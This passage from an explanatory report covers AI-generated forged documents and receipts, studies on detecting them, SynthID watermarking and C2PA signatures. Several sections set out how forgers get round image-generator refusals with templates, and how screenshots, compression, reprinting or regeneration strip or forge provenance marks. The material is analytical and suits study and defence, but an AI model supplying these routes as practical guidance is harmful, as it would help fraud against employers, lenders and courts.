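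There were many changes, including a new $20 note and the launch of the CDS. In November 2001 federal sentencing guidelines became tougher on people who manufacture counterfeits, even in small quantities. The publicity campaign for the coloured $20 of 2003 raised public recognition of the note's features to 85 percent. Police were active throughout, and the National Research Council gave the Secret Service much of the credit for the low American counterfeiting rate. Judson thinks better notes and public education probably contributed to the later decline, but says it is impossible to know how much each factor mattered.

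Single events can also distort the figures. The rate for $100 notes more than doubled between 2004 and 2005, and the U.S. Treasury traced the rise to counterfeits in deposits from Peru. A researcher who knew only the national rate might have blamed printers or the design of the note.

Card payments also complicate the figures, because they give forgers fewer chances to spend a fake. The usual rate compares counterfeits with the amount of cash in existence, which kept growing in the United States even as electronic payments spread. Counterfeits per million cash payments would be a better measure of the risk to shops.

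Economic theory gives another reason for caution. In a model by the economist Yvan Lengwiler, which Judson summarises, counterfeiting settles at either zero or a high level. If this is even roughly right, a safeguard might be important in preventing a collapse of trust but have no visible effect on the yearly figures while counterfeiting is low.

The most serious gap is in the data. The National Research Council described counterfeiting as a flow with four stages: production, stockpiling, passing and circulation. To measure a safeguard's effect, researchers would need to know how many notes each class of forger moves from one stage to the next. They know how many notes police seize and how many fakes people report, but they lack most of the other figures.

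The figures leave out most of the cases in which these measures worked. Industry representatives told the committee that even basic note-reading machines catch 90 percent of domestic counterfeits, but the machines usually return the note and nobody counts it. There is also no public count of how often the CDS refuses an image. The central banks said the software could not track users, which meant it also could not report blocked forgeries.

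Researchers could still learn a lot from the gradual introduction of the CDS. Some printer models had it before others, so they could compare counterfeits made on protected and unprotected printers over the same period. If *P* is the number of counterfeits per million protected printers and *U* is the number per million unprotected ones, the estimated effect is:

$$(P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}})-(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})$$

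Subtracting the second change removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a police campaign, a new $20 note or a fall in cash payments. The result would exaggerate the benefit if forgers moved to unprotected printers, so researchers would also need the combined total for both groups. The calculation requires a list of protected models and the dates they gained the software, but the central banks have kept the names of participating companies confidential.

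To show whether tracking dots help catch forgers, police would have to publish how many fakes they tried to trace, how often they identified a machine and how often this led them to the forger. Comparing printers with and without dots could then show whether the dots also discouraged people from forging notes.

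## Forged documents and images made with AI

Fake receipts and identity documents are harder to count than counterfeit banknotes because no single agency collects them the way the Secret Service collects fake money. Many published figures come from companies that sell fraud-detection software and benefit when the problem looks large.

The main official evidence concerns American banks. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury office that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, said reports of suspected AI fakes had been increasing since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with altered or generated pictures of driving licences and passports, sometimes adding stolen personal details. Some used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. These were the banks' suspicions, and a bank cannot always tell whether a forger used AI or an ordinary image editor. FinCEN asked banks to include a standard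 key term in future reports, which should make cases easier to count.

Banks often found the fakes by rechecking a customer's documents. An image search might show that the face came from an online gallery of AI portraits, or two documents might contradict each other. In other cases the account looked suspicious, for example because the customer withdrew money as soon as it arrived.

### OnlyFake's passports and driving licences

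The best-documented seller of such pictures is OnlyFake, a website that charged about $15 for an image of an identity document. Its founder, Yuriy Nazarenko, began by editing scans in Photoshop, and a good fake could take him a week. He then made reusable templates and built a website that filled them in with each customer's details, according to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), which is based partly on interviews with him. He added generative AI only later. *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of the interview, says the AI made the faces and backgrounds. Nazarenko bought scans of real documents through the messaging app Telegram and made the templates from them.

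OnlyFake was therefore mostly a template business, although it advertised its "neural networks". The announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, does not mention AI. It says that customers could order driving licences for all 50 states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. They could choose whether the result looked like a scan or a photograph of a document lying on a table.

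A photograph was enough because many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges let new customers send a picture of their identity document. A picture lacks most of the protections that issuers build into the document, since nobody can tilt it to see the ink change colour, hold it up to a window or feel the raised printing. For 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*, a reporter used one of OnlyFake's pictures to pass the identity check at OKX, a large cryptocurrency exchange.

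To support the forgery, OnlyFake added false location coordinates to the file's hidden data and made it appear that a smartphone had taken the picture, according to PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* (2024). This data was a provenance mark, a mark that shows where a file or page came from, but it had no digital signature, so anyone could change it.

Investigators caught the seller through his business, as they often caught counterfeiters who printed money in bulk. 404 Media reported that the site went offline after the press exposed it in early 2024, but it must have returned, because FBI agents began buying fake American documents through it that May. Nazarenko had also cashed out his earnings through an exchange account in his own name. Romania extradited him to the United States in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in February 2026. In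 June a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. The United States deported him in August.

Prosecutors said that OnlyFake produced at least 10,000 fakes between about 2021 and 2024. The real number could be much higher, since Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, equal to the price of 80,000 documents at $15 each. However, customers paid in cryptocurrency, which may have risen in value. OnlyFake's claim that it could make 20,000 documents a day was probably advertising. Antipov reports that imitators have since appeared and that the market for digital fakes has survived.

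### Receipts and expense claims

Fake receipts changed more suddenly, in spring 2025, when OpenAI released a model that could produce realistic images containing readable text. Earlier image generators garbled lettering, which made them nearly useless for documents. UTS's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) warned of the new capability a week after the release. A casual forger no longer needed a template or Photoshop skills. A forensic investigator quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* said the difficulty of using Photoshop had previously held people back.

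The most widely quoted figures come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. In March 2025, none of the fake receipts it caught were made with AI. By September the share was about 14 percent, according to TechRadar's *Workers are scamming their employers using AI-generated fake expense receipts*, and by mid-May 2026 it was 70.8 percent.

The 71% figure is the AI-generated share of the fake receipts that AppZen flagged. PYMNTS's headline, *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, is therefore wrong, since expense fraud also includes genuine receipts for things the company should not have paid for. The figure also does not show whether the total number of fakes rose, because people who already faked receipts may have switched to AI tools. AppZen's co-founder Verma Kunal said fakes were still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts, according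 to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

The amounts were small too. AppZen counted 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143, or about $200 per employee and $850 per company. The average AI fake was for about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. Kunal thinks employees choose low amounts because many companies approve small claims automatically. One person submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and the most that any one person claimed was about $12,900.

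A survey for Emburse, another expense software company, suggests the practice is far more common. Four in ten American employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* puts the sample at 2,000 business professionals in the United States and Britain. According to PYMNTS, 19 percent invented a purchase, 15 percent inflated a real one and 6 percent recreated a receipt they had lost. PYMNTS describes these as shares of the people who had faked a receipt, but they add up to 40 percent, so they must be shares of everyone asked. Recreating a lost receipt may break company rules without costing the company money.

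The survey's figure of 40 percent of employees is hard to reconcile with 745 people at 174 companies. A survey paid for by a company that sells the remedy is weak evidence for such a high number, though many people may have done it only once and AppZen's software must miss some fakes.

At least some of these fakes probably had a provenance mark when their makers downloaded them. OpenAI told FOX Business in 2025 that all its images included C2PA metadata (*Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*). C2PA is the standard behind Content Credentials, which are digitally signed records of a file's origin and edits. It is unclear from AppZen's totals how many receipts still had such a record when employees submitted them, or how many came from hosted generators.

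### Payslips, refunds and courtroom evidence

Forgers can also use AI to edit a genuine file. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that started with 47 real bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar files belonging to one of the researchers. AI agents used a PDF editor to replace the owner's name, address and account numbers with those of three invented loan applicants, producing 134 forged files. The amounts, dates and page layouts stayed the same.

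The AI only changed some text, and the fonts and layout came from the bank or employer. No image generator was used, so none could have added a watermark.

The team hired three people who had worked in lending to review one applicant's files each, without telling them that anything was fake. The reviewers returned 132 judgements and passed 115 files as clear. Only 14 judgements, or 10.6 percent, gave a reason that pointed to a real edit. All 14 concerned numbers that did not match, such as an account number that changed between two parts of a statement. The editing process had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers had left them in. The reviewers found none of the forgeries in files without such a mismatch.

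Some reviewers also suspected the forged statements because the pages looked cropped or had odd backgrounds, but the genuine statements looked the same.

The study is too small to give a detection rate for the lending industry. It had only three reviewers, one of whom changed 18 answers from suspicious to clear after reporting a labelling mistake. Each was paid $25 or $30, and may have been less careful than they would be with a real loan. The set contained no genuine files, so the study could not measure how often the reviewers would have rejected honest applicants. The research also came from Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection. Still, the type of clue that worked is informative and matches FinCEN's advice to look for documents that contradict each other.

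Disputes over damaged goods raise a different problem, since the forged item is a photograph of an event and has no issuer. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes 2025 press reports of customers who allegedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or broken goods to get refunds. The shopping platforms said they could not tell whether AI had made the pictures. Also in 2025, a California court rejected an AI-generated video that claimed to show a real witness, and it penalised the people who had submitted it.

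### What generators refuse to make

A company hosting a generator could block requests for forgeries, much as Photoshop blocks users from opening images of banknotes. This is harder with receipts because people have ordinary reasons to want a picture of one, such as for a film prop or a training course, and the company cannot tell which receipts will end up in an expense claim.

Tan and colleagues asked six image generators, including models from OpenAI and Google, for realistic photographs of the kind people use as evidence. One of the ten categories was receipts and similar lists. Each generator eventually produced an image for all 200 prompts, although the researchers retried after errors. They used the interfaces meant for programmers, and consumer apps may refuse more requests.

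In response to the receipt reports, OpenAI told FOX Business that it acted when it found violations of its usage policies and was trying to balance preventing misuse with creative freedom. Such action may include banning the forger's account, but by then the forger already has the picture.

Providers have better grounds for refusing to make banknotes and passports. These have fixed designs that a filter can learn, and few people have a good reason to want a realistic new one. But a forger can get round such a refusal with OnlyFake's method, in which a template supplies the document and the generator only has to make a face and a carpet. Neither request looks suspicious, and an ordinary image editor can combine the pieces. FinCEN also warned that users can alter open-source tools to remove their controls.

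### How well people and software spot the fakes

Tan and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of people and AI models. They collected 200 genuine photographs and had each of the six generators imitate every one. They showed 20 images, half real, to each of 136 people without forensic training, and had four general-purpose AI models judge the whole set. People were right 64.8 percent of the time when they gave a definite answer, but the results depended heavily on which generator had made the fake.

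| Generator | Fakes that people caught | Fakes that AI models caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 97.6% |

People did about as well as chance against the three hardest generators. In a later test, researchers used GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model, to change totals, dates and other details in more than 3,000 receipts and forms, and people identified the fakes 50.1 percent of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

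Participants were unusually suspicious of receipts. They missed only 29.1 percent of the fake ones, the third-lowest rate of the ten categories, but they also rejected 51.3 percent of the real ones. They knew some images might be fake, which probably made them warier than a clerk would normally be. The lending reviewers had no such warning and passed nearly everything.

The AI models made the opposite mistake, missing most fakes from the better generators but never labelling a genuine photograph as fake. The lack of false alarms is useful for a first check, but the set had only 200 genuine photographs, so an error rate of 1 in 100 could have gone unnoticed. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model for receipts, classified 90 percent of them correctly.

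Software built to detect AI images does well in some tests. In *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), most detectors recognised over 95 percent of the pictures made by GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the first wave of AI receipts. It does less well on documents. For *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), Fu, Yan and colleagues took 545 photographs of real documents and 545 of everyday scenes, and used the same generators to make fake versions of both. They set each detector to accept 95 percent of the genuine images. The best one caught 72.7 percent of the fake scenes but only 59.4 percent of the fake documents.

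One reason is that detectors usually examine a piece from the centre of the image. On a document, that piece may be mostly blank paper, which contains few traces of the generator. Detectors did better on areas with more text, and training them on such areas improved the results. But a detector that works well on one kind of forgery may not work well on another. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) describes earlier research in which detectors trained on computer-made forgeries failed on documents that professional editors had altered by hand.

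These error rates matter more when fakes are rare. If *p* is the share of receipts that are fake, *d* the share of fakes a checker catches and *f* the share of genuine receipts it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged receipts that are really fake is:

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose 1 receipt in 1,000 is fake. With the best detector in the test by Fu and colleagues, *d* is 0.594 and *f* is 0.05, so only about 1 flagged receipt in 85 would be fake. With the untrained people's error rates, it would be about 1 in 720, so a company that accused everyone whose receipt looked wrong would mostly accuse honest employees.

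### From the generator to the clerk

Suppose an employee asks a hosted generator for an image of a $48 restaurant bill on crumpled paper. The file may include a signed record of its origin and an invisible watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can find. If the employee uploads it directly, software that looks for either mark has a good chance of detecting the forgery.

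A screenshot does not keep the signed record, because it is a new file containing only what was on the screen, often at a different size. The employee may not be trying to hide anything, since a screenshot is a normal way to save a picture on a phone.

Sending the screenshot through a messaging app typically shrinks and compresses it again. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice but some detectors rely on. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which many detectors fell to nearly 50 percent accuracy on lightly compressed images. An invisible watermark may survive better because its designers can plan for compression.

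The employee could then print the picture and scan or photograph the page. Printing turns the pixels into dots of ink or toner, and scanning turns the dots into new pixels with slightly different colours and edges. The new file's metadata may correctly show that an ordinary phone took the photograph that morning, even though the receipt in it is fake.

Printing can also add a clue. A colour laser printer may cover the page in tracking dots. These may include a date, which could be weeks after the supposed dinner, as happened with the Pokémon cards. But a quick phone photograph may not capture such small dots, and the employee may own an ink-jet printer.

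Photographing the screen is quicker than printing, but it can leave moiré bands like those in a scan of a banknote's fine lines. Companies that check identity documents want to detect such pictures. To help test their software, *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides 497 ordinary photographs of receipts and 804 of receipts displayed on phone and laptop screens. According to Treasury News Network, some forgers skip these steps and just add fake scanning marks to the image.

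A $48 claim may be small enough for the company to approve automatically. If a clerk does look, they will probably see a small picture on a screen. Tan and colleagues imitated this by showing images at most 450 pixels high and turning off zoom. Looking for longer did not seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72.0 percent of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6 percent, probably because people spent longer on the difficult images.

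The clerk is more likely to catch a fake by checking the receipt's details than by judging its appearance. They can add up the items, or look for the payment in the company's card records, where an invented dinner will have no match. AppZen's software also catches some fakes, so PYMNTS goes too far in calling this kind of checking the only defence left. The card check fails if the employee claims to have paid in cash or with their own card. The restaurant could still confirm whether it issued the bill, but few clerks will phone to check a $48 receipt.

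## SynthID and other invisible watermarks in AI-generated images

A screenshot of the forged $48 receipt has no signed record, but it may still contain an invisible watermark. The best-documented example is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023. Google adds it to all the images its AI products generate, and OpenAI began adding it to its own images in May 2026. SynthID works on a similar principle to Digimarc's signal in banknotes, but it has to mark whatever picture a customer asks for, without a noticeable delay, whereas a banknote's designers only have to fit the signal into one piece of artwork.

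### How software learns to hide a mark

SynthID uses two neural networks, programs that learn from examples (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025). The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixel values. The decoder gives a picture a score, which should be high if the encoder has marked the picture and low if it hasn't.

The two networks learn together by repeating the same steps many times:

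1. The encoder marks a picture.
2. The training software edits the marked picture and an unmarked one at random, for example by cropping, compressing or rotating them.
3. The decoder scores both.
4. The software adjusts the networks to make wrong scores less likely, while keeping the encoder's changes too small to see.

In mathematical terms, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that solve

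$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

where *x* is a picture, *τ* is a random edit and *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The right answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one, and the symbol 𝔼 means an average over many pictures and edits. The condition on the right keeps *d*, the visible difference between the original and the marked copy, below a small limit *ε*.

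The encoder learns a pattern that survives editing because the decoder has to find it afterwards. A stronger mark survives more edits and can hold more data, but people are more likely to see it. To test visibility, the developers looked at marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40 and 60 percent, close to guessing.

Plain pictures are harder to mark because they have little detail to hide the changes. Gowal and colleagues mention logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white images as difficult cases, and say the system can leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked. This could matter for forged documents, because a clean scan of a payslip is mostly white, while a photograph of a crumpled receipt on a wooden table has plenty of texture.

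Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the mark in pictures people have already downloaded. The decoder therefore has to keep recognising old versions of the mark, much as shops have to accept old banknotes.

### Marks in the starting noise

Some researchers hide the watermark earlier, while the generator is making the picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture. The provider can choose noise that looks random but contains a secret pattern, traces of which remain in the finished picture. A detector runs the process backwards to estimate the original noise, then checks it for the pattern.

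Marking a picture while it is being generated can avoid any loss of image quality, since nothing alters the picture afterwards. But checking for the mark requires running the generation process backwards, which is slow, and the mark depends on how the particular generator works. Google wanted one mark for all its present and future generators and expected to check pictures far more often than it made them, so it chose to mark finished pictures.

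### From a score to a verdict

The decoder's score means little until engineers decide how high it must be to count as a detection. One method in *SynthID-Image* compares the score with those of pictures known to be unmarked:

$$p=\frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

Here *n* is the number of unmarked pictures and *k* is the number of those that score at least as high as the picture under test. If 9 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score that high, *p* is 10 divided by 10,000, or 0.001. A detector that reports a mark only when *p* is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag about 1 unmarked picture in 1,000, as long as the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload.

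Engineers can run the same test against marked pictures and have the detector give no verdict when a score fits neither group well. This reduces both kinds of error, but leaves more people without an answer.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to other companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of edit, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting for each. They set each system's detection threshold to average 0.1 percent false positives under the harshest edits. The table shows the share of marked photographs that each system detected.

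| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest setting | Best competitor, harshest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.8% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Rotation and other spatial changes | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

The competitors did about as well on simple changes but much worse on rotated pictures and combined edits. StegaStamp, an older system, did best on image quality but also left the most visible flaws.

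These results are impressive, but they come from SynthID's own developers, who chose the edits and trained their system to withstand common ones. Some competing systems may never have been trained on the same edits. The test also used ordinary photographs and digital edits, so it does not show how well the mark works on a page of text or whether it would survive printing and scanning.

OpenAI is more cautious on its help page about these marks, warning that heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable. Even taking a screenshot or converting the image to JPEG, it says, may make the watermark harder to find.

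### How many alarms are right

As with fake receipts, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare marked images are. In a hypothetical check of one million images, 1 percent are marked, and the detector finds 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 990 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 989,010 | 990,010 |
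| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 9,990 alarms, 9,000 are correct, or about 90 percent. If only 1 image in 10,000 were marked, the same detector would find 90 of the 100 marked images and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct.

This is still far better than software that looks for general signs of AI. If 1 receipt in 1,000 contained a watermark, nearly 1 alarm in 2 would be correct, compared with 1 in 85 for that software. The difference arises because the watermark detector in this example wrongly flags one-fiftieth as many genuine receipts.

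A correct detection shows only that an image contains a watermark, not that anyone committed fraud. The count of missed images also leaves out every fake from a generator that adds no watermark.

### What the mark identifies

The public checkers show which company's tools processed an image, but not how. OpenAI says a mark does not show whether its software made the whole picture or edited one a user uploaded. An honest customer's photograph of a broken vase, brightened with ChatGPT, may therefore carry the same mark as a picture of a broken vase generated entirely by AI.

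SynthID-O can store a 136-bit code, enough to give every image its own number. Gowal and colleagues describe using the code to distinguish between models and between the companies that use the system. A provider could also use it to identify a customer, much as tracking dots identify a printer.

The decoder finds it harder to read the whole code than to notice that a mark is present. After edits of random strength, it read 99.59 percent of the bits correctly on average. If every bit had the same independent chance of being right, the chance of reading all 136 would be

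$$0.9959^{136}\approx 0.57$$

or little better than even. Real errors probably cluster in the most heavily edited pictures, so the calculation is only a rough guide. A provider can improve the odds by storing a shorter number and using the remaining bits to correct mistakes.

Even a perfectly readable code would lead to a person only if the provider had kept the right records.

| What the mark identifies | What the code contains | Records needed to reach a person |
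|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider's number | A searchable log of images and the accounts that made them, plus customer details |
| Model | A number for the model | The same records, though the search is narrower |
| Image | A different number for each image | A log linking that number to an account, plus customer details |
| Account | A number for the account | Customer details |

Customer details might include a name, payment card or IP address. An AI provider is in some ways better placed than a printer manufacturer to supply them, because it deals directly with the customer each time they make an image. But someone with a free account may have given only a disposable email address.

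OpenAI says its marks contain no details about the user, their organisation or the prompt. The marks could in principle still contain a number that only OpenAI could look up, though the company does not describe one. Neither OpenAI nor Google explains on its help pages whether it keeps a log that could link a marked image to an account, and neither offers to trace one for the public. Police could seek account records through the courts, as with other online services, but the provider would first have to identify the account that made the picture.

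A mark that identifies only the provider avoids most of the privacy objections to tracking dots. A journalist's source could use ChatGPT to edit a picture without the mark itself identifying them. For the same reason, the mark is much less useful to investigators than a printer's serial number.

### Removing a mark

*SynthID-Image* includes a threat model, which lists what attackers might want and what they might have access to. An attacker may want to remove the mark from a fake so that it passes as genuine, or add a forged mark to a genuine picture to discredit it. Other attacks, such as stealing the decoder or its secret keys, mainly make these two easier. Attackers are most dangerous if they have the decoder, or both the marked and unmarked versions of the same picture.

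Google keeps its SynthID encoder and decoder private, so most outsiders can only submit images and see the result. Murdoch learned a lot about Photoshop's banknote detector this way, but he had the software on his own computer and could run as many tests as he liked. Google's public checkers have daily limits, which make such testing much slower.

Privacy does not protect against every attack. Other researchers have found that redrawing a picture with a second AI model can remove its watermark. Gowal and colleagues made SynthID withstand weak, ready-made versions of this attack, which leaves open how well it resists stronger ones. They write that perfect security is impossible, and that they concentrated on making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. The 99.72 percent detection rate measures how well SynthID survives everyday edits, so it does not show how often it would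 stop a determined forger.

Some marks fail without any attack. In July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's checker missed cropped images from Meta's own generator, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). Google's SynthID Detector can't find Meta's marks, so this failure is not evidence of a weakness in SynthID.

People who favour watermarks can reply that ordinary users rarely attack them. An employee who invents a $48 dinner wants to save time and is unlikely to study watermark removal. The seller of the fake Pokémon cards left tracking dots with a 2024 date on paper supposedly from the 1990s, even though anyone could have read about the dots online. Google's emphasis on surviving cropping, filters and compression makes sense if most marks are lost by accident.

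The reply is reasonable, but there are no public figures on how often people try to remove marks. The reply also depends on removal staying difficult. Once an expert puts a removal method into an easy-to-use website, a casual forger no longer needs any skill, just as OnlyFake's customers did not need to know Photoshop. A determined forger can more simply use a generator that adds no mark.

### Forging a mark on a genuine photograph

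A forged mark could do more harm than a missing one, because it gives people a reason to reject real evidence. If a customer's genuine photograph of a smashed parcel carried a forged mark, the seller could claim that the image came from ChatGPT, and a public checker would appear to confirm it. Copiers have a harmless version of this problem, since the five rings can make a copier refuse to copy an otherwise blank page.

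In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2025), Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum forged the watermarks of two systems that hide the mark in a generator's starting noise. With only one marked image and an unrelated model, they could add a provider's mark to a real photograph without the secret key or the provider's generator. They could also remove marks with a similar method.

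This is a serious result for the two systems, whose designers had presented them as unusually robust. It does not show that SynthID has the same weakness, because SynthID marks the finished picture and its detector does not reconstruct the starting noise. Gowal and colleagues also trained the encoder to tie each mark to its picture, so that copying the mark to another picture should not work, but their published detection rates do not measure how often such copying fails.

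They suggest a second check that does not rely on the watermark. The provider would store a fingerprint of each image it generates, a short list of numbers summarising what the picture looks like. An image would count as the provider's only if it contained the right code and its fingerprint resembled a stored one. If a forger copied a mark onto a photograph of a smashed parcel, the photograph would fail this test unless the provider had generated a very similar picture.

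Fingerprints take up storage, and false matches become more common as the collection grows. Gowal and colleagues expect a provider would have to delete old fingerprints after a certain time. A shop checking last week's photograph might then be better protected than a court examining one from five years ago.

### Who uses SynthID and who can check for it

Google first gave selected journalists and researchers access to its SynthID Detector website in 2025. It opened the site to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the site can detect marks from its partners OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Apple will follow soon. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also names the voice-generation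 company ElevenLabs as a partner.

Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) puts the number of marked images and videos at more than 100 billion by May 2026. According to Constantin, the total was more than 180 billion by October, and Google's checkers in its search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app were handling just over a million requests a day. The two totals imply that companies were marking more than half a billion files a day, or several hundred for every check. Most marked images are therefore probably never checked with these tools, and many don't need to be.

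Each checker looks for a different set of marks.

| Checker | What it looks for in images | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Users must sign in, with a daily limit and no automated bulk checks |
| Gemini app | Google's SynthID marks, and Content Credentials | About 10 images a day |
| OpenAI's website and programming interface | OpenAI's SynthID marks and Content Credentials | Automated checks allowed up to a limit |

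A clerk who checks a receipt generated with ChatGPT in the Gemini app can therefore miss a watermark that the SynthID Detector would find. This is confusing because Google runs both tools and the watermark uses Google's SynthID technology.

Google's guidance on negative results is also inconsistent. The help page for the Gemini app, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, states that if the app finds no mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but it also states that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. The SynthID Detector's guidance is more careful. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that a negative result from the detector does not rule out AI, because the picture may come from another company's generator or heavy editing may have damaged the mark. In very rare cases the detector can also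 find a mark in a picture that never had one.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) takes a similarly careful view, saying that the company's checker will not reach a definite conclusion when it finds nothing. The picture may be older than the watermark, or come from a product that does not add one. OpenAI excludes some older models it plans to withdraw, including GPT-Image-1.5, whose fakes people spotted only about half the time in Tan and colleagues' test.

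AppZen's figure of 70.8 percent for expense claims is from mid-May 2026, and OpenAI announced its use of SynthID on 19 May. Any ChatGPT receipts in that count probably had no SynthID mark, so even a perfect SynthID detector would have missed them.

Newer fake receipts are easier to catch, but only if someone checks receipts in large numbers. Google bans automated bulk checks on its site. OpenAI lets businesses build its checker into their own software for free, but limits how many files they can check. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and researchers can apply for a higher limit. OpenAI currently excludes commercial fraud prevention from that programme, so an expense software company cannot use it to screen every receipt its customers submit.

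## Digital signatures on generated files and on genuine documents

Anyone can check a digital signature using public information, and the signature either passes or fails. SynthID's detector, by contrast, gives a picture a score, and Google keeps the detector's workings private. AI companies sign their images to show where the images came from. Passport offices and some other issuers sign genuine documents instead, so that a fake fails the check however good it looks.

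### Signing a payslip

A signer has two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key so that others can check signatures. To sign a document, software reduces it to a short number called a hash, then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature.

A toy version fits on paper. Suppose a payroll office has the private key 7 and publishes the numbers 3 and 33 as its public key. A payslip shows monthly pay of 2,400, and the toy hash simply adds up the digits, giving 6. The office raises the hash to the power of 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

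$$6^{7}\bmod 33=30$$

The signature is 30, and the office prints it on the payslip. A lender checks it by raising 30 to the power of 3:

$$30^{3}\bmod 33=6$$

The signature gives 6, which matches the sum of the digits in 2,400. If the employee changes the figure on the page to 3,400, the digits add up to 7 and the check fails.

Real signatures need much larger numbers and a stronger hash. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, so real keys of this type use numbers more than 600 digits long, which no published method can factor in a useful time. With the toy hash, changing 2,400 to 4,200 would also go undetected, because the digits are the same. A real hash changes completely when one character changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used standard, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different documents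 with the same SHA-256 hash.

A successful check shows that the document has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. The lender still needs to know whose key it is, because a forger can create a new pair of keys in seconds.

### What Content Credentials record

Content Credentials, the main system for signing images and videos, follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials was a Leica in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

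Each signed record, called a manifest, contains a set of statements about the file, a claim that ties those statements to the signer, and the signature itself (C2PA, 2025). Two statements are compulsory. One lists what the signer did, such as creating or editing the file. The other normally links the record to the file through a hash of the file's contents. If someone moves the record to another image, the hash won't match that image's contents.

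An edited picture can include the records of the pictures that went into it. For example, an edited photograph of a vase might have the camera's record inside the editor's record, each with its own signature. An AI image can include the prompt.

The manifest includes a certificate to show whose key made the signature. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular company or product. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, and checking software then looks for the authority on C2PA's trust list. Web browsers identify websites in much the same way, using lists of trusted authorities.

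A valid signature does not show that the signed statements are true, because a signer can also sign false ones. C2PA warns that the check covers only whether the record is intact and comes from a trusted signer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) concludes that people should trust the content only as far as they trust the signer.

### Which platforms keep the record

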